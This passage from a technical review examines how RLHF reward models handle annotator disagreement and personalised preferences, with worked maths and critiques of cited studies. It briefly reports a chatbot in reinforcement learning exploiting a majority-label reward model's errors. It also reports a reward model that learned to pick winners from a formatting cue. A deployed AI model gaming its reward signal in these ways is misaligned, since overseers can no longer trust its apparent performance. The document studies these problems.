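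We can see why by setting the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward to zero. For every response a, this gives

Σ σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ P(a preferred to b)

where both sums run over the other responses b. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give any response any reward.

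A response can have the highest Borda count without being the majority's favourite. If 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then B has the highest Borda count even though the majority prefers A.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
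| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

In one example, a majority of annotators prefers response A to both B and C, but B gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to C. Without C in the data, A would get the higher reward. With C included, the fitted reward for B is about 0.3 higher than for A, so the model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda count.

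Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like A best falsely reported that they preferred C to B, the averages would become 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, and A would win.

Their other results concern how strongly people feel. Each person adds a response's percentile in their own ranking to its Borda count, regardless of how strongly they prefer it to the next one. In one hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would slightly prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs.

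If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can recover average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They don't see this only as a defect, because a method that fully counted how strongly people feel would give the most influence to those with the most extreme preferences.

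The researchers also tested a real mixture, the HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged one half for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on the whole dataset, without labels showing which criterion applied. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. The wording of a request probably often reveals which criterion applied, so the criterion was only partly hidden from the combined model. The text usually offers fewer such clues when annotators are anonymous.

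### Cycles and richer representations

The cost of pooling also depends on which responses the model can tell apart. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study rewards of the form r = g(φ(x, y)), where φ turns a prompt and response into a vector, the embedding, and g is any function of that vector. They compare the loss L(r) with L*, the loss of an ideal predictor that knows every pooled probability. The excess loss splits exactly into two parts:

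L(r) − L* = embedding loss + agreement cost

The split depends on p̃, which for each pair is the average of the pooled probability p̄ over all pairs that the embedding can't distinguish from it. The embedding loss is the average divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between p̄ and p̃, and it arises when the embedding treats different responses as the same. The agreement cost is the average divergence between p̃ and the probability the reward predicts. It arises when no scalar reward fits p̃, or when g is poorly chosen.

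Their example has three responses, described by two yes-or-no features as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Three groups of equal size could produce this cycle if each ranked the responses consistently but started at a different point in the cycle. Each preference has log-odds of log 2, so the log-odds around the cycle sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, but a scalar reward requires this sum to be zero.

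If the embedding contains only the first feature, the first and third responses have the same embedding and must get the same reward, although people prefer the third. If it contains both features, all three responses have different embeddings, but the model still can't fit the cycle. In either case, the best available reward function gives all three responses the same reward, and the excess loss is 0.038 (averaged over random pairs, including a response paired with itself). This loss is entirely embedding loss in the first case and entirely agreement cost in the second.

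For an embedding with d dimensions, Dong and colleagues prove the lower bound

L(r) − L* ≥ 2e_d + (ℓ_δ² / 2) P̄_d

e_d is the mean squared difference between p̄ and p̃. P̄_d is the weighted probability that three random responses form a cycle in which every preference is at least δ away from 0.5, with less weight on cycles that include a lopsided preference. ℓ_δ is the log-odds at the margin δ. In the example, with δ = 1/6, the bound is 0.037 for one feature and 0.012 for both. It is tight in the first case and loose in the second.

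The theory assumes that each annotator has a fixed utility for every response and chooses with Bradley-Terry noise. It also assumes that each larger embedding preserves every distinction the smaller one made, and that the reward's predictions are never more extreme than p̃. Under these assumptions, as dimensions are added, e_d never increases and a lower bound on the cycle term never decreases. Dong and colleagues conclude that the largest representation may be worse than one of intermediate size.

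That conclusion is too strong for the best achievable fit, because with nested embeddings g need not use the extra dimensions and can still reproduce any reward that was available before. The lowest achievable loss therefore can't rise as dimensions are added, and any increase in the minimum agreement cost must come with at least as large a fall in embedding loss. In the three-response example, the two changes exactly offset each other. A lower bound that is smallest at an intermediate dimension doesn't imply that the loss is smallest there too.

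The experiments used joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings (Sushi) and people's comparisons of chatbot answers (MT-Bench). Dong and colleagues represented the items with pretrained sentence encoders and fitted one score to each group of items that an embedding couldn't separate. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose on all three datasets, as predicted. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. The best reward can't behave this way, so the likely cause is imperfect fitting. Dong and colleagues used a fixed gradient descent schedule, and in the versions based on direct preference optimisation they averaged existing rewards without refitting them.

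Nobody has measured this split on the hidden states of a reward model. Different responses almost always have different hidden states, so the embedding loss should be close to zero. Nearly all the excess loss would then count as agreement cost, including any part caused by restricting the head to be linear, which the theory doesn't consider. Cycles may be a minor problem in practice. In the Chatbot Arena votes described earlier, the best scalar reward lost about 0.0013 bits per vote, or 0.0009 in the units used here. A richer representation exposes a reward model to more of the annotators' disagreement, but this alone is no reason to prefer a poorer one.

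### What an even split can mean

When annotators split evenly between two responses, each half may firmly prefer a different response, everyone may be wavering, or everyone may find the responses equally good and pick at random because they must choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases.

They describe each pair of responses A and B by three numbers. The average preference μ is the probability of choosing A minus the probability of choosing B. Lasting disagreement τ is the variance, across people, of each person's own average preference. The third number, α, is the probability that someone would decline to choose if allowed. Forced choices reveal μ, because a share (1 + μ)/2 of people choose A. They leave τ and α free to take any nonnegative values that satisfy

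α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

At an even split, μ is zero, so τ can have any value from 0 to 1. The table shows what would happen in each of the three cases if researchers asked for more than a single forced choice.

| Cause of the even split | τ | α | Same person changes their answer when asked twice | People abstain when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer each response | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
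| Everyone finds them equal | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same people again shows whether their disagreement lasts, and letting them abstain shows when they have no preference. Researchers need both methods to distinguish lasting disagreement, temporary disagreement and lack of preference.

In the bullet-point example, 70% of people value bullet points at +2 and 30% at −2, so people choose the bulleted version 65% of the time. The share would be the same if everyone valued bullet points at 0.63. Two randomly chosen people would disagree 45% of the time in either population. Asking the same person twice distinguishes the populations, because the two answers would differ 21% of the time in the divided population and 45% of the time in the uniform one. Saravanan and colleagues show that τ is twice the gap between the between-person and within-person disagreement rates, which gives 0.49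 for the divided population and zero for the uniform one.

The method assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from their underlying preference. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, the method will overestimate lasting disagreement. The only tests used synthetic data that satisfied the method's assumptions. In those tests, a rule that used forced choices alone did little better than chance at deciding whether to treat disagreement as noise, adapt to different users or ask for more information. A rule that also used repeats and abstentions reliably made the right decision.

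Their result limits what we can conclude from the causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to individual taste, but they based this on reading the responses and did not ask the annotators again. The same annotator may choose the longer answer one day and the shorter one the next.

Forced choices may also hide many cases where people find more than one response acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three people who judged them. The paper interprets this as evidence that several cultural viewpoints coexist. However, people accepted 65% of all responses, and if each judgment had independently had a 65% chance of being "acceptable",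 about 80% of prompts would have met the same standard. The result still shows that people often accept several answers, though someone can find two answers acceptable and still prefer one.

### Vote shares or majority labels

When several people judge a pair, developers can train on the share who chose each response or keep only the majority's choice. If a share q chose the first response and m is its reward minus the other's, the loss with vote shares is

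−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(m))

which is lowest when σ(m) = q. Training on every vote separately gives the same average loss. A majority label replaces q with 1 or 0, so a 3–2 vote looks the same as a unanimous one.

Majority labels also make the reward depend on the number of voters, even when nobody's opinion changes. In the bullet-point example with 70% at +2, the pooled log-odds are 0.63. If three random annotators judge each pair, the majority chooses the bulleted version 72% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.95. With five, the log-odds rise to 1.20, and the reward for bullet points grows with them.

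Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Llama reward models both ways in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. As expected, training on vote shares produced smaller reward differences between chosen and rejected responses. The table gives some of their RewardBench results. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 would score 0.25.

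| Training data | Model size | Accuracy, vote shares | Accuracy, majority | Brier, vote shares | Brier, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| MultiPref | 3B | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref | 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.203 | 0.244 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1B | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.204 | 0.198 |
| HelpSteer3 | 1B | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.222 | 0.252 |
| HelpSteer3 | 3B | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
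| PersonalLLM | 1B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 0.239 | 0.270 |

Neither vote shares nor majority labels consistently produce the more accurate reward model. Vote shares usually give better probabilities. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, they gave lower Brier scores in all seven comparisons, though the difference for HelpSteer2 was tiny. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot trained against the majority-label model soon began to exploit that model's errors, as judged by a separate reward model.

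These experiments leave out the clearest cases of disagreement, because the researchers discarded every pair with an exactly even vote. In PersonalLLM, the votes come from ten reward models, not from people.

Developers don't need several votes per pair to learn vote shares. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained AI judges to state the probability that people would prefer a response. One version of Gemma-2-9B learned from 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, and another from 50,000 prompts with one vote each. The second predicted vote shares more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.076 versus 0.097. The two versions also used different training methods, so the number of prompts may not explain the whole difference. The votes came from Gemini playing various personas. But the result fits the theory, in which single anonymous votes are enough to identify the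 average preference.

### Reading disagreement from a reward model

Zhang and colleagues found that a small difference between the rewards for two responses does not reliably indicate disagreement among annotators, even though a reward model trained on vote shares should give similar rewards when people are divided. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random pair with strong disagreement above a random pair without it, where 0.5 is chance. Six ordinary reward models, including those trained on every individual vote, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. A small difference is ambiguous in any case, because it should also appear when everyone agrees that two responses are equally good.

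Models trained to predict a distribution of rewards did somewhat better. One that predicts a mean and a variance for each response scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another, which predicts how many annotators will give a response each rating from 1 to 5, scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. So the text of the responses contains some information about whether people will disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) similarly reports that its predicted distributions more often have several peaks when human ratings are more divided.

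Siththaranjan and colleagues trained similar models on the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF, separately and together. They measured the fraction of the variation in reward that comes from differences between responses rather than from spread within each response's predicted distribution. In their mean-and-variance model, this fraction was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together, so the model's predictions reflected the conflict between the two halves even though the training data did not label it. A second version of the model predicts a probability for each of several reward levels. Scoring responses by a pessimistic estimate from this version cut the rate of preferring harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

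Fang and colleagues use two linear heads on the same hidden state, one for the mean reward and one for the variance (after a function that keeps it positive). This gives disagreement a direction of its own, at least by design. The probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is then

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where r is the mean, s² the variance and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every r and s by the same constant leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices alone can't fix the scale of the variance. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so the constant could even differ from prompt to prompt. A high variance on one prompt and a low one on another therefore needn't mean that people disagree more about the first. An even vote says nothing about the variance at all, because it requires only that the two means be equal.

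To fix the scale, Fang and colleagues added two labels for each response, one recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and the other whether it exceeds a high one. On MultiPref, this raised the RewardBench accuracy of the 3B mean-and-variance model from 73.2% to between 78% and 82%. But the labels came from a single score given by another reward model or an AI judge, so the variance may reflect how hard that score is to predict, not how much people disagree. The gain in accuracy could come from copying a stronger model, since the reward model that supplied one set of labels scores 93.1% on the same benchmark.

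Two other kinds of uncertainty are easy to mistake for annotator disagreement. *RewardUQ* (2026) explains that a Bradley-Terry reward model treats the reward as fixed and attributes all randomness in the labels to noise in people's choices. Any remaining uncertainty about the reward comes from limited knowledge and should shrink with more data, unlike lasting disagreement. The uncertainty direction in *One Bias After Another* represents hedged wording in a response, not whether annotators would agree about it. Removing this direction changed the preferred response in 257 RewardBench 2 pairs, and an AI judge rated the newly preferred responses as expressing more uncertainty, at 3.29 out of 10 compared with 2.40.

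No published study appears to have trained a linear probe to predict annotator disagreement from the frozen hidden states of an ordinary reward model. Results from the distributional models don't show whether such a probe would work, because training those models can change the hidden states.

The usual linear probe on the difference between two responses' hidden states would be unsuitable for predicting how much annotators disagree. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the difference vector, and so the sign of any linear function of it without an intercept, but people disagree just as much in either order. A linear probe on the sum of the hidden states would avoid this problem but miss disagreement over features such as bullet points. People who differ about bullet points disagree when only one response has them, and have nothing to disagree about when both or neither do. To detect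 this, a probe would have to measure the size of the difference regardless of its sign, for example by squaring it, which a linear probe on the two states can't do.

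## Looking for separate directions for separate people

Some preference datasets record which annotator made each choice, so researchers can look for a separate reward direction for each person instead of fitting one to everyone. If annotators' reward vectors differ, together they would also determine more of a concept's direction than a single reward head can.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that shows how much personalisation could help if we already knew people's tastes. A player tries to pick whichever of two responses a random person would choose. A player who knows who the person is does at least as well on average as one who doesn't. In the earlier example, 70% of people value bullet points at +2 and 30% at −2. A player who doesn't know the person should always pick the bulleted version, which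 matches the person's choice 65% of the time, while a player who does know can match it 88% of the time. If everyone had the same tastes, knowing the person wouldn't help, and Barreto and colleagues show that a personalised model may then need more data than one that isn't personalised to reach the same accuracy.

### A shared basis with personal weights

Fitting a separate 4,096-dimensional reward vector to each person would take far more comparisons than most people provide. *EXACT* (2026) tested separate reward models for individual PRISM participants, who supplied about 20 pairs each. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 59%, depending on the language model.

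The usual solution is to have everyone share a few directions. Person u's reward for response y to prompt x is then

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V w_u

Here e(x, y) is the response's hidden state in a frozen model, V is a matrix whose K columns are directions in the hidden-state space, and w_u is a list of K weights for person u. The product V w_u, a weighted sum of the columns, is that person's direction and serves as their reward head. With eight columns, each person adds only eight numbers to estimate. Training uses the ordinary pairwise loss to fit V and everyone's weights together. For a new person, developers keep V fixed and fit only that person's weights.

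*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses this model with weights that are never negative and add up to one. With a single column, everyone's weight must be 1, so everyone gets the same reward. Even if the weights didn't have to add up to one, every positive weight would rank responses in the same order. If the column represents bullet points, no non-negative weight can describe someone who dislikes them.

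Adding a second column that points the opposite way solves this problem. People who like bullet points have all their weight on the first column, people who dislike them have it all on the second, and people who don't care have it split evenly. In general, non-negative weights need m + 1 columns to express every mixture of likes and dislikes along m directions (up to some maximum strength), while weights that can be negative need only m. The constraint therefore severely limits a model with one column but hardly matters with twenty.

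The data do not determine the individual columns of V, because for any invertible K × K matrix R, replacing V with VR and every w_u with R⁻¹w_u leaves every reward unchanged. Suppose the first coordinate of the hidden state is politeness and the second is brevity. Ann's direction is (1, 1) and Bob's is (1, −1). The columns of V could be politeness and brevity, with weights (1, 1) for Ann and (1, −1) for Bob, or they could be Ann's direction and Bob's direction, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first column has a cosine of 1 with politeness in one version and 0.71 in the other, but both versions predict the same choices. Only products such as V w_u, and the space that the columns span, have a definite meaning. LoRe's constraint on the weights rules out many of these changes but not all. With three columns, for example, a slightly larger triangle can still contain everyone's direction.

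### Principal components of the difference vectors

Researchers can also look for shared directions without knowing who made each choice. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. They applied PCA to the difference vectors of about 550,000 preference pairs. PCA doesn't determine which way a component points, so they used 50 components and their negatives as 100 reward heads. They call the result Decomposed Reward Models.

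To adapt to a new preference, the method measures each head's average loss L on a few labelled pairs and weights the head in proportion to e^−L. These weights are never negative, but the weighted sum can still represent opposite preferences because every component appears with both signs.

Some components seem to match recognisable qualities. With a reward model based on Gemma 2B, component 9 reached 96.4% accuracy on pairs that test for humour, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary head trained on the same data. Component 12 did best on storytelling and creativity, and the first component did best overall, though it barely beat the ordinary head. The researchers used the test pairs to pick the best of 100 heads for each quality, which inflates the reported scores. But if the heads had guessed at random on 80 pairs, the best would typically have scored only about 64%.

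The table shows the percentage accuracy after adaptation. RPR is a benchmark in which each category calls for a different quality, such as humour or scientific rigour. The ranges for random heads cover two ways of generating the heads.

| Model and benchmark | Labelled pairs | Ordinary head | 100 random heads | PCA heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, RPR | 5 | 71.4 | 77.1–84.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, RPR | 5 | 84.4 | 82.3–87.5 | 93.1 |
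| Gemma 2B, RewardBench | 15 | 73.3 | 78.6–78.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, RewardBench | 15 | 87.1 | 85.7–86.8 | 88.5 |

The PCA heads did best in every row, but random heads also did well. For Gemma on RPR, the better set of random heads achieved about 70% of the PCA heads' improvement. Much of the benefit must therefore come from the labelled pairs, which the ordinary head never saw. Each "user" in these tests is a quality, such as humour or safety, rather than a person. The results show that a few examples can steer a frozen model towards such a quality, but not that real people differ along the PCA components.

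Luo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect preferences to lie along principal components, but it contains an error. They shift the difference vectors to have an average of zero and approximate the model's error on a pair, 1 − σ(m), by 1/2 + cm for small margins m. This gives the equation cΣw = 2λw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the difference vectors and λ > 0 sets a penalty on the length of w. If c were positive, any nonzero solution w would be a principal component. But c is −1/4, so a nonzero w would require Σ to have a negative eigenvalue. Covariance matrices have none, so the only solution is w = 0.

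The average difference vector points from rejected responses towards chosen ones, so subtracting it before PCA removes the main evidence of what people prefer. Reversing the label on a pair turns its difference vector z into −z, but PCA uses the products zzᵀ, which stay the same. Apart from a small effect of the labels through the average, the components therefore describe how responses tend to differ, whether or not people care about those differences.

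### Starting from named dimensions

With PCA, someone still has to work out what each component means. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) names the dimensions first. A language model reads pairs of options, writes reasons for choosing each one, and condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas or "emotional depth" for films. The language model then judges which option in each of many pairs is higher on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model turns these judgments into scores. For each dimension, a linear regression predicts the scores from each option's vector, and its coefficients give the dimension's direction. The vectors come from a sentence encoder, a network that represents a text's meaning, and not from a reward model.

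The table shows how much variance these directions capture in the difference between two random options' vectors, so it measures how texts differ, not how people's choices differ. PCA captures the most variance possible with a given number of directions.

| Domain | Directions | Share of variance | Share of PCA's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15.1% | 57.8% |
| Films | 10 | 14.6% | 46.8% |
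| Wines | 15 | 17.2% | 53.0% |
| Chatbot responses | 15 | 6.2% | 14.4% |

People don't care about most of the ways two texts differ, so a low share isn't necessarily a failure. Random pairs of chatbot responses may also answer different prompts, so much of their variance could come from subject matter.

Wojtowicz and colleagues then ran two experiments in which 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers fitted personal weights on the ten named directions. For the roughly 150 people in each experiment who only made choices, the named directions predicted held-out choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. They also did at least as well as the top ten principal components, so restricting the model to named directions didn't reduce accuracy.

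The other participants saw what the model had inferred from each choice and could correct it. Some could only keep or remove an inference, which raised accuracy by 4.5 points for dilemmas but made no significant difference for films (−0.7 points). Others could adjust the model's estimate of how much they liked something, which raised accuracy by 2.3 and 2.6 points. In all four groups, people preferred the summary of their tastes that used their corrections, even where accuracy hadn't improved. Someone's approval of such a summary is therefore weak evidence that it predicts their choices.

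Neither experiment compared personal weights with a single set of weights for everyone. If most participants agreed about which actions were more ethical, one shared direction might have predicted their choices just as well.

### Splitting the weights into shared and personal parts

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, make this comparison for reward models. They write each person's weights as w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is personal, so that

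r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u)

V w̄ is the population direction, and V(w̄ + δ_u) is the direction for person u. The weights can be negative, so the same column of V can represent opposite tastes. Training penalises the squared lengths of V w̄ and V δ_u separately to limit overfitting. Setting every δ_u to zero after training shows how much accuracy the personal parts add.

Eldagla and colleagues used frozen hidden states from a Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, and two datasets that identify annotators. They included 1,029 people from PRISM, with a median of 15 held-out pairs each. The other dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,000 comparisons from representative samples in five countries, according to *PRISM-X* (2026). Its annotators were told to follow their own opinions and not an external rubric (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025), so individual tastes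 should have had a good chance to appear. Eldagla and colleagues used its English data from 200 annotators, with a median of 225 pairs each.

On held-out Community Alignment pairs, the Skywork model's own reward head scored 64.0%. With five or more columns, Reward Basis Decomposition averaged 67.0% and LoRe 60.8%. LoRe had memorised its training data, scoring 99.5% on it, compared with 72.5% for Reward Basis Decomposition.

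However, all of the new method's improvement came from the population direction. Setting the personal parts to zero changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. The researchers found the same result with every penalty they tried on the personal parts, including no penalty, and for people with at least 200 or 250 pairs.

Personal weights didn't help with new people either. The researchers fitted V and w̄ to 140 people, then gave the model between 5 and 50 pairs from each of 60 others. The population direction alone scored 66.6% on these 60 people. Adding personal weights lowered the score to 65.4% with 5 pairs per person and 66.1% with 50. On PRISM, too, a person's own direction predicted their choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else.

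### Could the method have missed individual tastes?

To check that the method can find personal directions when they exist, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial people with different likes and dislikes among ten qualities. All of them judged the same pool of responses. For 37% of the distinct pairs, two of the artificial people disagreed about which response was better. A single direction shared by everyone scored 52.2%, while each person's own direction scored 91.1%. On average, a person's own direction was about 40 percentage points more accurate than someone else's.

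This test is easier than it sounds, because the method scored 89.0% with only one column, where people can differ only in the sign and size of one weight. Most of the disagreement must therefore have been between two groups with opposite preferences along one direction, even though the researchers built the people from ten qualities. LoRe scored 50.9% with one column and 88.8% with two, as expected from the argument about signs. Even on these artificial data, the method matched only about half of the people to their own direction.

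In a second test, the researchers planted a preference in the real PRISM hidden states. They removed each difference vector's component along a chosen direction, then added a signal along that direction that was positive for one group of people and negative for the other. Without the signal, accuracy was 53.9%. With a signal half as long as a typical difference vector, it rose to 82.7%, using 15 pairs per person. So PRISM has enough data per person to reveal a strong, simple division.

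But the planted signal was very large. A vector's component along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/64 of the vector's length, and the signal was roughly 32 times that. The only other strength reported is eight times larger still. We can't tell from these tests how weak a taste can be before the method misses it.

Eldagla and colleagues say their result concerns what this method can recover from these hidden states and data, and doesn't show that individual preferences are absent. They tested only one reward model and two datasets, and people's tastes might be weaker than the planted signals or take a different form. For example, a taste might be decodable only from an earlier layer, or depend on an interaction that no linear function of the last hidden state can express. The dataset may also have too few people for V to include the right directions, since Barreto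 and colleagues found that the benefits of their personalised model grew with the number of annotators and how much they disagreed.

The result would also make sense if much of the disagreement in these datasets came from people wavering between answers. Single forced choices can't distinguish wavering from lasting differences in taste, as discussed in the previous section.

### Gains from other personalised models

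Bose and colleagues reported that personalisation helps. In their original experiments, LoRe beat a single pooled reward direction by 8.5 points on PRISM (71.0% against 62.5%) and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on comparisons of Reddit summaries.

The PRISM result turned out to be unreliable. When Eldagla and colleagues examined LoRe's public code, they found that it stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list. Only the rejected responses therefore had brackets and quotation marks around them, and the model could pick the winner from these marks alone. Once Eldagla and colleagues formatted both sides the same way, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%. In private correspondence, Bose and colleagues attributed their higher published figures to this bug. LoRe had also done as well on new people as on those in its training data, despite having fewer than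 four labelled examples from each new person. In hindsight this looks suspicious, because a formatting cue that works for everyone would produce the same pattern.

The code also loaded the wrong reward head. It used a column from a matrix inside the last transformer block instead of the Skywork model's trained weights, so the comparison with the original reward model was wrong as well. It is unclear how much either error affected the Reddit results, which come from only 40 annotators.

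*PEBS* (2026) reports that an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model, fine-tuned on pooled PRISM data, scored 64.0% on people it hadn't trained on. Eldagla and colleagues' population direction scored 63.3% on PRISM in one run. The two tests used different splits, but they suggest that a single shared direction on frozen hidden states can do about as well as a fine-tuned pooled model.

Many of the larger gains come from simulated people. On PersonalLLM, Bose and colleagues report 93.8% for LoRe and 86.4% for a pooled model when tastes were most diverse, and 96.0% and 93.2% when they were most alike. Each simulated person's reward was a weighted average of ten existing reward models' scores, with non-negative weights that add up to one. LoRe assumes this structure, so it ought to do well there. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses PersonalLLM and two other common benchmarks, whose "users"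 are built from different aspects of response quality. Success on such data, like success on Eldagla and colleagues' artificial people, shows that a method can find personal directions when they exist.

There is some evidence of real individual differences in the Community Alignment dataset. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features that explain people's choices, and reports that giving each annotator their own weights on subjective features improved predictions on this dataset. This conflicts with Eldagla and colleagues' result only if both methods should be able to find the same differences. A model that lets people differ only on subjective features has less noise to fit, so it might pick up weak differences that a more general model misses. Running both methods on the same annotators and pairs would help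 settle this.

Another approach gives a transformer a few of a person's choices as context and has it infer that person's reward. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that the inferred reward can remain biased even with unlimited examples. In the paper's model, the transformer averages the person's difference vectors, each given a plus or minus sign according to the choice, and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix. The average depends nonlinearly on the person's reward vector, so no single matrix can recover every reward vector from it. Including how long people took to choose removes the bias.

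Sun, Xu and Wei prove this only for a simple one-layer transformer, though they present it as a basic limit of binary choices. Logistic regression can recover a linear reward vector from enough binary choices if those choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the difference vectors span the space. Eldagla and colleagues fitted each person's weights directly, so the theorem can't explain why they found no benefit.

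### Perpendicular directions that give similar scores

Eldagla and colleagues also compared the population direction with the Skywork model's reward head. The two vectors are almost perpendicular, but they score responses similarly.

| Measure | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between population direction and reward head | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| Correlation between their scores | 0.630 | 0.749 |
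| Accuracy of reward head | 59.0% | 63.6% |
| Accuracy of population direction | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Accuracy after removing the head's component | 62.9% | 66.3% |

The explanation is the same as for ArmoRM's nearly perpendicular but correlated outputs. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors being scored, the correlation between the scores from v and w is

vᵀΣw / √(vᵀΣv × wᵀΣw)

The cosine is the same formula without Σ. The two give the same value when the hidden states vary equally in every direction, but real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others.

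Suppose hidden states have two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 20 and 1. The reward head is (1, 0) and the population direction is (0.05, 1), so their cosine is about 0.05. The population score is 0.05 times the first coordinate plus the second. Each term has a standard deviation of 1, so half the score's variance comes from the coordinate that the head uses. The correlation between this score and the reward is √0.5, or about 0.71.

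Something close to this happened on Community Alignment. When the researchers removed the head's component from the population direction, the correlation between the scores fell from 0.749 to 0.078. In the example, it would fall to zero. These figures imply that the hidden states vary about 19 times as much along the head as along the rest of the population direction. Eldagla and colleagues say that removing this component leaves accuracy unchanged, and conclude that the improvement in accuracy doesn't come from the head. Accuracy was nearly unchanged on PRISM, but on Community Alignment it fell by 4.2 points, more than half of the population direction's lead over the head.

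On PRISM, the scores still had a correlation of 0.553 after the removal made the two vectors exactly perpendicular. A second example shows how this can happen. It uses the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) and four hidden states that vary more in the first coordinate than in the second.

| Hidden state | Score along (1, 1) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 4 |
| (−3, 1) | −2 | −4 |
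| (−3, −1) | −4 | −2 |

The directions are perpendicular, but the scores have a correlation of 0.8 because both scores depend on the first coordinate in the same way, and that coordinate varies most. The scores rank a pair differently only when both items in the pair have the same first coordinate.

A large cosine can be just as misleading. The directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 30, the scores along these directions have a correlation of −0.8.

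A low cosine between two reward directions, even one near zero, doesn't show that they express different values. The most convincing evidence comes from fitting a population direction to each of two random halves of 941 Community Alignment annotators. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.372, but their scores had a correlation of 0.92. The first half's direction was also almost as accurate on the second half's held-out pairs as the second half's own direction, at 67.0% compared with 67.2%. Choices provide little information about coordinates in which responses hardly differ, so two fits can disagree about those coordinates and still predict nearly the same choices.

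The population direction is more accurate than the head on both datasets, so it must rank some pairs differently. An ordinary logistic regression trained on the same pairs was also less accurate than the population direction, scoring 57.6% on PRISM and 64.9% on Community Alignment. All three are single linear directions, so the gap between the population direction and the logistic regression must come from how the researchers fitted them, for example from the penalties they used.

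### The model that writes the examples matters

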